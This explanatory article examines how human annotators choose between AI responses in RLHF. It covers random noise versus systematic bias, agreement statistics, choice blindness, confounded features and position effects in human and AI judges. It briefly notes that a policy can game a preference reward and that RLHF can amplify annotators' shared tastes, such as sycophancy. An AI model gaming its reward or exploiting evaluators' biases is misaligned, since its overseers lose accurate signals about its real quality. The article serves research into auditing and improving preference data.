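# Why annotators prefer one AI response over another, and what a reward model should learn from it

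## Preference labels and the reward models trained on them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Usually, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many thousands of these picks to score any response, and further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but people can still choose between two answers. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

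The annotator is the person who chooses between responses, and may be a paid worker, an expert or an ordinary user casting a vote. The recorded choice is a preference label, and the language model being trained is the policy. Nearly all of a reward model's information about what people want comes from these labels, so anything that influenced the annotator's choice can affect the model's scores. Often that influence is the quality of the answer, but it can also be the answer's length, its position on the screen, or how long the annotator had been working.

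### How a comparison runs

Lambert uses a pair of responses like the following to show how much of a response is style. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One response briskly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other opens with sympathy, then suggests doing a single run-through and picking one or two points to get across. The annotator has to choose between them even though neither is wrong.

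Anthropic's task for an early assistant is a good example of these tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how a crowdworker typed a message asking for help with any text-based task, received two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation continued from there, typically for about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic deliberately gave workers few instructions. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and otherwise mostly let them decide what helpful and harmful meant, hoping that varied data would make up for lighter checking. Commercial buyers now tend to write much longer instructions. Lambert describes intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities.

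Some rating scales let annotators call a tie, and others don't. A common five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the annotator has to favor one response. Bai and colleagues also recorded strength of preference, but they used it only to drop pairs where the worker had chosen the weakest setting, and they counted all remaining comparisons equally. A forced choice between two answers that seem equally good is nearly random, so dropping those pairs probably removes some noise, but it also loses the information that the two responses were close. The chosen response isn't necessarily good, since it may only be less wrong than the other.

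### From labels to scores

The standard reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. To fit it, developers need an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap between them. A gap of 0 predicts an even split. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring response, rising to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. This is why Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *HelpSteer2* that such scores are comparable only between responses to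 the same prompt.

For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model's current scores give to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Repeated small adjustments to the model lower the average loss and move the predicted percentages towards the observed ones.

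Bai and colleagues tested the assumption on comparisons they had kept out of training. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels, the share of correct predictions followed the logistic curve closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels was slightly underconfident. So the formula is a decent approximation, at least for responses like those in the training data. It still assumes that one number per response captures everything relevant to the choice, and that each label is independent of the one before. Lambert has reservations about both assumptions, since a single score combines many considerations and preferences can shift over a long run of examples. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the annotator held a preference in the first place.

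### From scores to the policy

With a reward model in hand, developers give the policy a batch of prompts, sample several responses to each, score them, and adjust the policy so that the high scorers become more likely. Left alone, this would drag the policy towards whatever odd text happens to score best, so the objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity to maximise as

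average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how hard the training pushes. In the ideal solution, each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. With β at 1, a response that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of 2.7. It gains by the same factor whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a taste the annotators happened to share, and this is how training can enlarge a bias already present in the labels.

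Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, which became popular in late 2023, trains the policy on the labelled pairs themselves, so faults in the labels affect the policy directly.

### Where human labels still count in 2026

When RLHF first took hold, human labels were the only reliable feedback for it. Other signals have since replaced them in much of this training. In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent tasks because it shapes taste well but correctness poorly. AI judges have also replaced some human labels. Anthropic used them as early as *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model judged harmlessness and humans still labeled helpfulness.

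*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that uses checkable rewards early and leaves RLHF, which handles open-ended tasks, until last. The preference reward is the easiest to game, and starting RLHF late shortens the time the policy spends training against it. That final stage raised the model's win rate on a set of creative-writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%, a larger gain than on the same benchmark's harder general prompts (83.1% to 89.1%). Amazon commissioned no new human labels for the recipe. It used an existing open reward model, so whatever had influenced that model's training data also influenced the rewards.

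Preference labels are also used to train and evaluate AI judges. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preference labels to train a judge that scores each response against written criteria. The judge earns reward when it gives the chosen response a higher score. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) evaluates an AI judge that compares websites by checking its choices against human ones. According to the same paper, a Bradley-Terry reward model can beat such a judge on accuracy and cost if there are enough labels from the same domain.

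It is hard to tell from outside how much of the leading companies' preference data comes from humans. Lambert reports that AI-generated preference labels do about as well as human ones in academic work, but that frontier labs still treat human preference data as a "competitive moat". He says a smaller labelling contract costs roughly $500,000, which suggests that the labs don't consider human labels fully replaceable. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, preference supervision remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

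### The public datasets

Much of the public evidence about annotators comes from a few datasets, which differ in who the annotators were and what their task was.

- HH-RLHF is the Anthropic data described above: US crowdworkers compared two responses at each turn of a conversation.
- On Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website compare answers from two unnamed models. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted more than 240,000 votes, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four buttons: A, B, tie, or both bad.
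- For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 US annotators rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, including helpfulness and correctness, with at least three annotators per response.
- For MultiPref, crowdworkers and subject experts compared pairs of responses, four annotators to a pair.
- For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated up to four responses at a time on a slider, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, stored as a number from 1 to 100.
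- For PluriHarms, 100 US participants rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100; Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, showed them no responses at all, so the data bear only indirectly on choices between responses.
- For Community Alignment, 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India picked the best of four responses, which gave Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 233,319 comparisons.

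Ratings hold more information than comparisons, since ratings can be converted into a ranking but not recovered from one. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly for that reason. They concede that a slider takes more effort to use, which adds noise, and that one person's 70 may be another person's 50.

### Random noise and systematic bias

Suppose the better of two responses deserves a score one point higher, and annotators choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Then 73% of labels favour the better response. If slips and lapses of attention flip one label in ten at random, the better response keeps nine tenths of its own labels and gains a tenth of the other's, so its share falls to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.269, or just over 68%. A reward model fitted to these labels would learn a gap of about 0.78 instead of 1. With 101 labels on the pair, the better response is still almost certain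 to have the majority. These errors are random noise that doesn't favour any kind of response, and the scatter they cause shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate. More labels don't restore the gap to its full size, but the better response still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels flip.

If the annotators instead share a taste for a confident tone, worth 1.2 points, and the worse response is the confident one, the gap becomes 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and only 45% of labels go to the better response. Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour the worse response, with a probability of about 84% for 101 labels and more than 99.9% for 1,001. This is systematic bias, an influence that pushes many labels the same way, so averaging does not remove it. It is easy to miss because, on pairs where the better response is the confident one, the same taste widens the gap to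 2.2 and about 90% of labels go to the better response, which makes the data look excellent.

Real labels do not always fit cleanly into one of the two kinds. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators in the PluriHarms ratings by how inconsistently they treated similar prompts. The more inconsistent half gave harm ratings that averaged about 13 points lower on the 100-point scale. The inconsistency looks like noise in each person's answers, but this group's ratings were lower overall, and a plain average would not cancel that out.

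### Agreement and kappa

A common check on labels is to have two annotators judge the same pairs and count how often they match. That count is raw inter-annotator agreement, and part of it is luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 70. If each picks response A half the time, chance alone would produce 50 matches, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. If each picks A 80 times out of 100, chance would produce 68 matches (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), and kappa falls to 0.06 because almost all of the agreement comes from their shared habit of picking A.

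Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers on some 320 comparisons, and called it poor. If both groups picked A about half the time, that is a kappa of 0.26. This is less bad than it sounds, because even two annotators who followed the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly would agree only 61% of the time (0.731² + 0.269²) on a pair whose scores differ by 1. Low agreement can come from careless annotators, close pairs, or people who want different things, and you can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

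For ratings, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa that counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after they clarified the guidelines, added human reviews, kept only the three closest ratings of each response and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. It reached 0.791 after they also dropped responses whose remaining ratings differed by more than two points. The clearer guidelines may well have improved the judging, but the later gains are partly automatic because discarding disagreements raises agreement. The final dataset leaves out about half of all annotations.

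High agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias either. If the annotators' preference for a confident tone rises from 1.2 points to 3, 88% of labels go to the worse response, and two annotators agree 79% of the time, compared with 61% for unbiased annotators on the same pair. Telling shared good judgment from a shared weakness requires changing one feature of the responses or the setting and seeing whether the annotators' choices change.

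## Finding out what caused a choice

An auditor can investigate why annotators picked a response in four ways. The most reliable and most expensive is to change one feature and see how the choices change. Most audits can start with a cheaper method, such as asking annotators for their reasons or searching an existing dataset for features that the chosen responses share. The fourth method is to show an annotator the same pair again, which measures how firm the choice was but reveals nothing about the reasons for it.

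### Asking the annotator

Some labelling tasks ask for a written reason with each choice. Reasons are easy to collect, but people can be quite wrong about what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a consumer survey they had run in shops. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was of the best quality and why. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually all the shoppers denied it.

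Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence choices through the smell of the garments. In another of their experiments, people watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. Most who saw the warm version found his accent and appearance attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Both groups denied that their feelings about the teacher had influenced these judgments. Annotators who rate correctness, coherence and helpfulness on separate scales could likewise be letting their overall impression of a response affect every rating.

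The two psychologists chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies show that such errors happen but not how often. *Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 philosophy article, also disputes the usual conclusion drawn from the stockings study. It argues that introspection concerns the process of deciding, whereas the stockings' position is a cause acting on that process. That may be right, but it doesn't help an auditor, who wants to know the causes.

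*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested people's reasons for choosing between AI responses. Fifty people from the crowdwork site Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, after the participant chose, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. In four of those ten cases, the page secretly showed the response the participant had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants did not object to any of their four.

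In 42 of the 200 cases (21%), the written reason fitted the rejected response that was now on the screen. In 69 cases (34.5%), it fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, although that response was no longer visible. Another 71 reasons (35.5%), such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to fit one response more than the other. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

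So annotators sometimes build a reason from the text in front of them instead of recalling why they chose. But because the swap came after the choice, the experiment gives more reason to doubt the explanations than the labels. Missing a swap doesn't prove that the first choice was arbitrary. A person can have good grounds for preferring one response and forget its wording a moment later. The 69 reasons that fitted the original choice suggest that many participants remembered something they had liked.

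The set-up also made the swaps easy to miss. The responses were only 50 to 500 characters long, and the justification page had no A or B label and no side-by-side view. Professional tools often keep both responses on screen, and Wu accepts that the rate may differ there. Language models classified the justifications. Two models agreed every time on whether someone had objected, which was simple to decide. Matching a reason to a response takes more judgment, and a second round of review changed 13 of those classifications.

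Participants may also notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people choose between pictures in a laboratory and swapped eight of each person's choices. When later asked to pick out the swaps, participants correctly identified 135 of the 206 they had let pass, or 65.5%. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others had thought the swaps were part of the experiment. The share was 83% for colour photographs and only 29% for black-and-white faces, so it depends heavily on how memorable the options are and can't be assumed to hold for short texts. Still, nine of Wu's participants described the manipulation in a closing questionnaire after objecting to none of their swaps. Wu argues that this makes no difference to a labelling pipeline, because an annotator who notices a swap and stays silent leaves the same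 record as one who doesn't notice. The written reason is poor evidence either way, since someone who noticed the swap and justified it anyway was making the reason up.

There is also good evidence that people can report what influenced their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, and then say how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes. Outsiders who saw all of a person's choices and earned a bonus for accuracy guessed the weights less accurately than the person did.

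These people probably did so much better than the shoppers because they saw a table listing the nine attributes for every option and were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. AI responses don't come with a table of their length, tone and accuracy, and Morris and colleagues warn that people may be less aware of attributes presented less explicitly.

PRISM is closer to ordinary annotation. Its participants said how much they cared about attributes such as factuality and helpfulness before they rated any responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated priorities with the ratings of 1,396 participants. People who said they cared more about an attribute gave higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on it. But on average they gave no detectable extra weight to the text feature meant to capture it,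 such as the density of names and numbers for factuality. Of all the features, length was the most strongly associated with ratings, and the survey had not asked about it.

Participants' comments were more useful. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. But a request had no detectable relationship to the ratings in the conversation it followed, so such comments seem to be better evidence of a person's general preferences than of what caused a particular choice. An auditor can use annotators' reasons to list possible causes, but needs other evidence to confirm them.

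### Relating choices to features

The second method needs no cooperation from annotators. An auditor measures features of each response, such as its length or whether it is correct, and fits a regression that predicts the choices. One common form is the Bradley-Terry model with the score written as a weighted sum:

r = b₁ × (feature 1) + b₂ × (feature 2) + …

Each weight b estimates how much a feature adds to the score when the other listed features stay the same. Suppose being correct has a weight of 2 and every extra 100 words a weight of 0.3. A correct response that is 100 words shorter than an incorrect one leads by 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 points, and the model predicts annotators will prefer it about 85% of the time.

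The weights describe one dataset and may not hold in another. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted linear models to automatically discovered features. Educational content had the largest positive weight in HH-RLHF, while conveying surprise had the largest in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes.

In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) applied a method related to regression to 5,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had released. They tagged each summary with its properties, using GPT-4 for those that required judgment, such as whether the summary served the same purpose as the original post or contained invented facts (hallucinations). Whenever annotators preferred one summary to another, they counted a win for each of its tags over each of the other summary's tags, excluding tags the two shared. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the wins to estimate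 a strength for each tag. In this model, the probability that one tag beats another is its strength divided by the sum of the two tags' strengths.

The strongest tag was serving the same purpose as the post, with a strength of 0.074, ahead of clarity, matching style and fluency. Having no invented facts came seventh, at 0.038. Annotators still seem to have minded invention, since having more than two invented facts was the weakest tag of all, at 0.007. By the formula, "none" beats "more than two" about 85% of the time. A single invented fact was not among the ten strongest or ten weakest tags. Annotators may have forgiven one error or not spotted it, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

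The method can also credit properties that didn't affect the choice. Hu and colleagues give an example of two summaries, with seven and eight tags that the other lacks, so one human choice between them produces 56 wins. If the annotator preferred the second summary, "one invented fact" would score a win over "medium length", although nobody compared those two properties. Good properties also tend to occur together (fluent and clear summaries were more often free of invention), and the method doesn't hold one property fixed while estimating another. The tags contain errors too. In a manual check, GPT-4 detected invention with 89% accuracy. The ranking is best read as a list of properties that winning summaries tend to have. It changes with the material, and for news summaries the two strongest tags both indicated great length.

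Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM has stronger controls. They compared each response only with others that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and controlled for which model wrote it and where it appeared on the screen. An increase in length of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) went with 5.56 more points on the 100-point scale. Relevance to the prompt went with 3.69 more points, and refusal language with 2.14 fewer. These weights describe the participants as a group. Participants had a median of only six conversations each, so Chen and colleagues could estimate individual weights only poorly, whereas Morris and colleagues had collected 100 choices from every person.

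### How a feature can predict choices without causing them

Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs. In 400 of them exactly one response is correct, and in 300 of those the correct response is the longer one. The annotators always pick the correct response in those 400 pairs and guess in the other 600.

| Pairs | Number | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the longer response is correct | 300 | 300 |
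| Only the shorter response is correct | 100 | 0 |
| Both or neither are correct | 600 | 300 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 600 |

Annotators choose based on correctness, not length, but correct answers tend to be longer. As a result, the longer response wins 60% of the time, and a regression with length as its only feature would give length a positive weight. This is called confounding. The auditor can detect it by looking only at the 600 pairs where correctness is equal, because the longer response wins exactly half of them.

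That works only if the auditor knows which answers are correct. Suppose a fact-checker spots the difference in half of the 400 pairs, regardless of length. The other 200 pairs end up among the apparent ties, and in 150 of them the longer response is the correct one. The longer response then wins 150 + 300 = 450 of the 800 apparent ties, or 56%. The false length effect is smaller but still present, and a larger dataset would make it look more certain.

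Controlling for too much causes the opposite mistake. PRISM participants tended to perceive longer responses as more factual. If length creates that impression, a regression that holds perceived factuality fixed will leave out part of the effect of length.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which recorded choices reveal causes, and two of them often fail. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both the responses people see and the responses they like. This condition fails when people write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon, and may also like jargon more than other users do. Second, the data must contain every combination of the features that matter. Complete answers usually need some elaboration, so few are also succinct, which leaves little data for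 a regression to separate the effects of completeness and succinctness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much such overlap reduces a reward model's accuracy, using simulated labels that rewarded truthfulness and instruction-following in fixed proportions. They varied how strongly the two were correlated in the training pairs. At a correlation of 0.6, the reward model predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new pairs of the same kind, but only 59.7% on pairs where truthful responses tended to follow instructions less well. At a correlation of zero, the figures were 69.3% and 64.5%, so testing only on pairs like the training data would miss most of the loss. The full dataset, UltraFeedback, is widely used and has a correlation of 0.63.

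### Repeating the item

Suppose 73% of the labels on a pair of responses favor response A. Perhaps every annotator leans towards A and would choose it 73% of the time, or perhaps 73% of annotators firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. We can't tell these cases apart with one label per annotator, because two different annotators would agree 61% of the time in either case. We can tell them apart by showing each annotator the pair twice. Annotators who lean towards A would repeat their choice 61% of the time, while those with firm preferences would always repeat it.

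An annotator who recognises the pair may repeat the earlier answer just to be consistent, so the auditor should leave plenty of other items between the two showings. A repeated choice isn't necessarily well founded, since the shoppers might have chosen the right-most stockings every time.

Reversing the order of the responses in half of the repeats helps with that problem. If annotators change their choice on 20% of repeats in the original order and 30% of reversed repeats, position probably accounts for the extra 10 percentage points. An auditor who reversed every repeat couldn't tell a position effect from ordinary inconsistency.

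### Changing one attribute at a time

To find out whether length affects choices, the auditor needs pairs of responses that differ only in length. One way to get them is to write a short and a long version of the same correct answer to each of 400 questions. The auditor then randomizes which version goes on the left and which annotator judges which question. Assigning annotators at random breaks the link between their interests and the prompts they judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this kind of random allocation across a representative population the gold standard.

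If the longer version wins 240 of the 400 comparisons, that is the same 60% as in the worked example, but correctness can't explain it because both versions are correct. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the 95% margin of error for 400 independent labels is about five percentage points either way, though it grows if a few annotators supply most of the labels. Repeating some pairs, half of them in reverse order, then shows whether the 60% reflects a slight preference or a strong one that only some annotators have.

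The auditor can use the same design to weigh one attribute against another. If they also write wrong answers in both lengths, they can pair long wrong answers with short correct ones and measure how often annotators choose the longer answer despite its error.

The hard part is writing pairs of responses that differ in only one attribute. Position is easy to change alone, since swapping two responses leaves their wording intact, but changing most other attributes changes something else too. Adding new facts to lengthen a response makes it more complete, and adding repetition makes it more tedious, so annotators may be reacting to completeness or tedium rather than length. Deleting "probably" to make a sentence sound more confident also changes its claim, and can make a true sentence false. Researchers have nevertheless run experiments that vary how assertive a response sounds.

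Language models can write variants cheaply. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses a strong model to write versions of a response at different levels of one attribute, then trains smaller models on them to recognise that attribute. An occasional sloppy rewrite probably does little harm in that training, but in an experiment on people, a rewrite that also tidies the grammar or adds headings introduces a second possible cause of their choice. The auditor can reduce this risk by having the model rewrite both versions, so that both have its style, and by asking separate annotators beforehand whether the versions differ in correctness or clarity. Making the same change in more than one way also helps. If responses lengthened with examples win and responses lengthened with background don't, annotators were rewarding the examples and not the length.

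Even a clean edit has the drawback of making the change conspicuous. When two responses differ only in length, annotators have little else to go on and may give length more weight than they would in an ordinary pair. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In PRISM, the weight on length was higher for longer prompts, and higher again in conversations about controversial topics. An experiment that used only short factual questions could therefore miss most of an effect that matters for other prompts, so the prompts should come from the same mix that the reward model will score.

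## Checking for effects of position in the pair

In published studies of human annotators, the effect of a response's position in the pair ranges from slight to overwhelming. The largest effect comes from an interface where people can accept one response without reading the other.

### What human annotators do

The annotators of HelpSteer2 rated each response separately and then compared the two. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) analyses these comparisons. Three to five people judged each pair, choosing whether one response was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not call a tie. The paper averages the three closest labels for each pair. By this average, Response 2 won 41.6% of pairs, Response 1 won 36.5%, and neither won the rest.

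Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference of 5.1 percentage points. Stronger models may have written Response 2 more often, or annotators may have favoured the response they read last (a recency effect). Most of the difference comes from "slightly better" choices, which went to Response 2 in 18.5% of pairs and to Response 1 in 14.8%. A weak position effect would produce this pattern, since it can only change the choice in close pairs. But the separate helpfulness ratings also favour Response 2, which was rated higher in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. That could mean Response 2 really was better a little more often, or that order influenced the ratings too. Annotators would have to see the same pairs in reverse order to settle it.

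For *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 75 workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker judged 15 pairs of answers to one question twice, once in each order, which gave 2,250 judgments. The page hid the answers behind two buttons, and workers had to double-click answer A's button and then answer B's before choosing.

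On average, workers picked the same slot both times for 20% of pairs, counting only whichever slot had the higher share. A worker who flipped a coin would pick the first slot twice for 25% of pairs and the second slot twice for another 25%, so inconsistent judgments alone could explain the 20%. A position effect would appear as a difference between the two slots' shares, but the published table gives only the higher share.

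The same study tested other influences on people. In the bandwagon test, the page falsely stated that 85% of people preferred one answer, then made the same claim about the other answer when the pair was shown again. Workers followed the claim both times for 47% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. An irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes apples and oranges, had a smaller effect (35%). To test for length, Koo and colleagues reused the labels from the order test and found almost no effect. Workers chose the favoured length 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The bandwagon result is a good reason to hide other people's votes from annotators.

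*PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, gives firmer evidence that position can have little effect. It repeated 10% of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and annotators chose the same response more than 90% of the time on average. Position therefore could have decided at most about a tenth of these choices.

Programmers behaved very differently in *Copilot Arena*. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built an extension for the code editor VS Code that offers two completions of the code a user is typing, one above the other. Pressing Tab accepts the top completion, Shift+Tab accepts the bottom one, and typing on rejects both. The extension randomises the order, so neither position should have better code on average, but the 1,642 users chose the top completion in 86% of their 11,604 votes.

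Users took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top completion and 9 seconds to accept the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude from the 6 seconds that users weren't pressing Tab automatically, but 6 seconds is also long enough to read only one short completion and decide it is good enough. The other timing data fit this second explanation. Users who accepted the bottom completion took longer when the two were similar, which suggests that they were comparing them, but users who accepted the top one showed no such pattern.

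*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) later reused these votes but kept only those for the bottom completion, because users may have accepted the top one without properly looking at the alternative. Since users chose the top completion 86% of the time, this filter discards about six votes in seven. The remaining votes all favor the bottom completion, so they can't be used to estimate a position effect.

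### Adding a position term

The Bradley-Terry model can account for position by giving the response in the first slot a bonus, b:

P(first response chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(first) − r(second) + b))

Suppose annotators choose response A 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds of a share p, ln(p / (1 − p)), give the corresponding difference in scores, which is 0.85 for 70% and 0.41 for 60%. The first value is the quality gap plus the position term b, and the second is the quality gap minus b. Half the sum of the two values gives a quality gap of 0.63, and half the difference gives a b of 0.22. With that b, annotators would choose the first of two equally good responses about 55% of the time.

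If half the annotators see each order, A wins 65% of the labels overall. A model with no position term estimates a gap of 0.62 from that 65%, so balancing the order loses almost nothing here.

The fitted gap shrinks much more when the position effect is strong. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges, but its algebra also applies to people. It shows that for responses of nearly equal quality, balanced order multiplies the fitted gap by about 1 − D², where D is the first slot's share of choices minus the second slot's share when the responses are equally good. The table applies the formula for b to the same true gap of 0.63.

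| First slot's share between equal responses | Position term b | A wins when first | A wins when second | A wins in balanced order | Gap fitted without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 55% | 0.22 | 70% | 60% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 81% | 44% | 63% | 0.53 |
| 86% | 1.82 | 92% | 23% | 58% | 0.31 |

In the last row, position decides so many choices that quality can change few of them. A still comes out ahead, but by half its true margin. Chi and colleagues fitted their leaderboard without a position term, so their scores are probably too close together for the same reason. The best and worst of their ten models are 0.22 apart, which predicts that the best beats the worst about 55% of the time. Correcting for position would widen the gap to roughly 0.46, which predicts 61%. The ranking should still be correct because the order within each pair was random.

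To estimate b for a whole dataset, an auditor can use the kind of regression described earlier. Each feature becomes the first response's value minus the second's, the outcome is whether the first response won, and the constant is b. One pair rarely has enough labels to estimate b well. In the worked example, 100 labels in each order would give a 95% margin of error of 0.29, so b could easily be zero. With 1,000 labels in each order, the margin falls to 0.09. It is therefore better to pool many pairs, perhaps with a separate b for each interface or group of annotators. The records must also keep the order that the annotator saw, because an auditor can't recover it from a dataset that lists only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response.

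### Why the effect varies

The same position term matters more for close pairs. With b at 0.22, swapping two equally good responses changes each one's share by 11 percentage points. If one response is better by 3 points on the score scale, swapping them changes its share by only 2 percentage points. The stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's survey were identical, so there was no difference in quality to outweigh the effect of position.

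Reading effort probably explains much of the contrast between Copilot Arena and the other studies. Copilot Arena's users were in the middle of their own work and only needed a completion good enough to keep, while Koo and colleagues' workers had to open both answers. The studies also differ in their participants and tasks, so comparing them can't prove that effort is the cause. Public chat arenas may fall somewhere in between. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the French government's arena, which shows responses side by side and has collected more than 250,000 votes. The paper warns that some users may not read both responses carefully. An auditor could check for this by estimating b separately for short and long responses, or by requiring a random subset of annotators to open both responses before voting.

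A single b also assumes that position nudges every choice by the same amount. Copilot Arena's 86% could instead mean that users accepted the top completion unread in 72% of votes and split evenly in the other 28%. Balanced order would then preserve only 28% of the true gap between nearly equal completions, compared with 48% if position nudged every choice equally. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues, 2019) introduced factorBT, a model for crowdsourced comparisons that allows for this kind of mixture. It assumes that some answers reflect quality and others reflect irrelevant factors such as screen position, and it ranked items more accurately than earlier models on real datasets.

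AI judges can have strong position effects too. Those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. The effect varies widely between judges and materials, and in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) order decided from 8% to 84% of a judge's choices.

### When randomising the order isn't enough

Randomising the order fails if a response's position stays linked to something else about it.

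Position may depend on which model wrote the response, as in Wang and colleagues' first explanation. Suppose two models are equally good, b is 0.22, and a software fault puts one of them first in 80% of pairs. That model wins 53% of the time despite being no better. Checking that every model comes first half the time overall won't always reveal the fault. If a model always comes first against one equally good rival and second against another, it will look better than the first rival and worse than the second. Liu and colleagues point out that the order has to balance within each comparison and for each judge.

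Generation speed can create the same link. If an interface puts whichever response finishes first at the top, faster models benefit from that position more often. Copilot Arena avoids this by waiting for both completions before showing either. Users are still less likely to accept either completion after a long wait, so speed affects who votes, and randomizing the order can't recover the missing votes. Chi and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

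They also added each model's response time to their regression, and slower models did slightly worse (a weight of −0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.00). Users saw both completions together and couldn't tell which had taken longer, so the weight probably reflects another difference between fast and slow models. Termignon and colleagues suspect that generation time may affect attention even when responses appear together, but they don't measure it.

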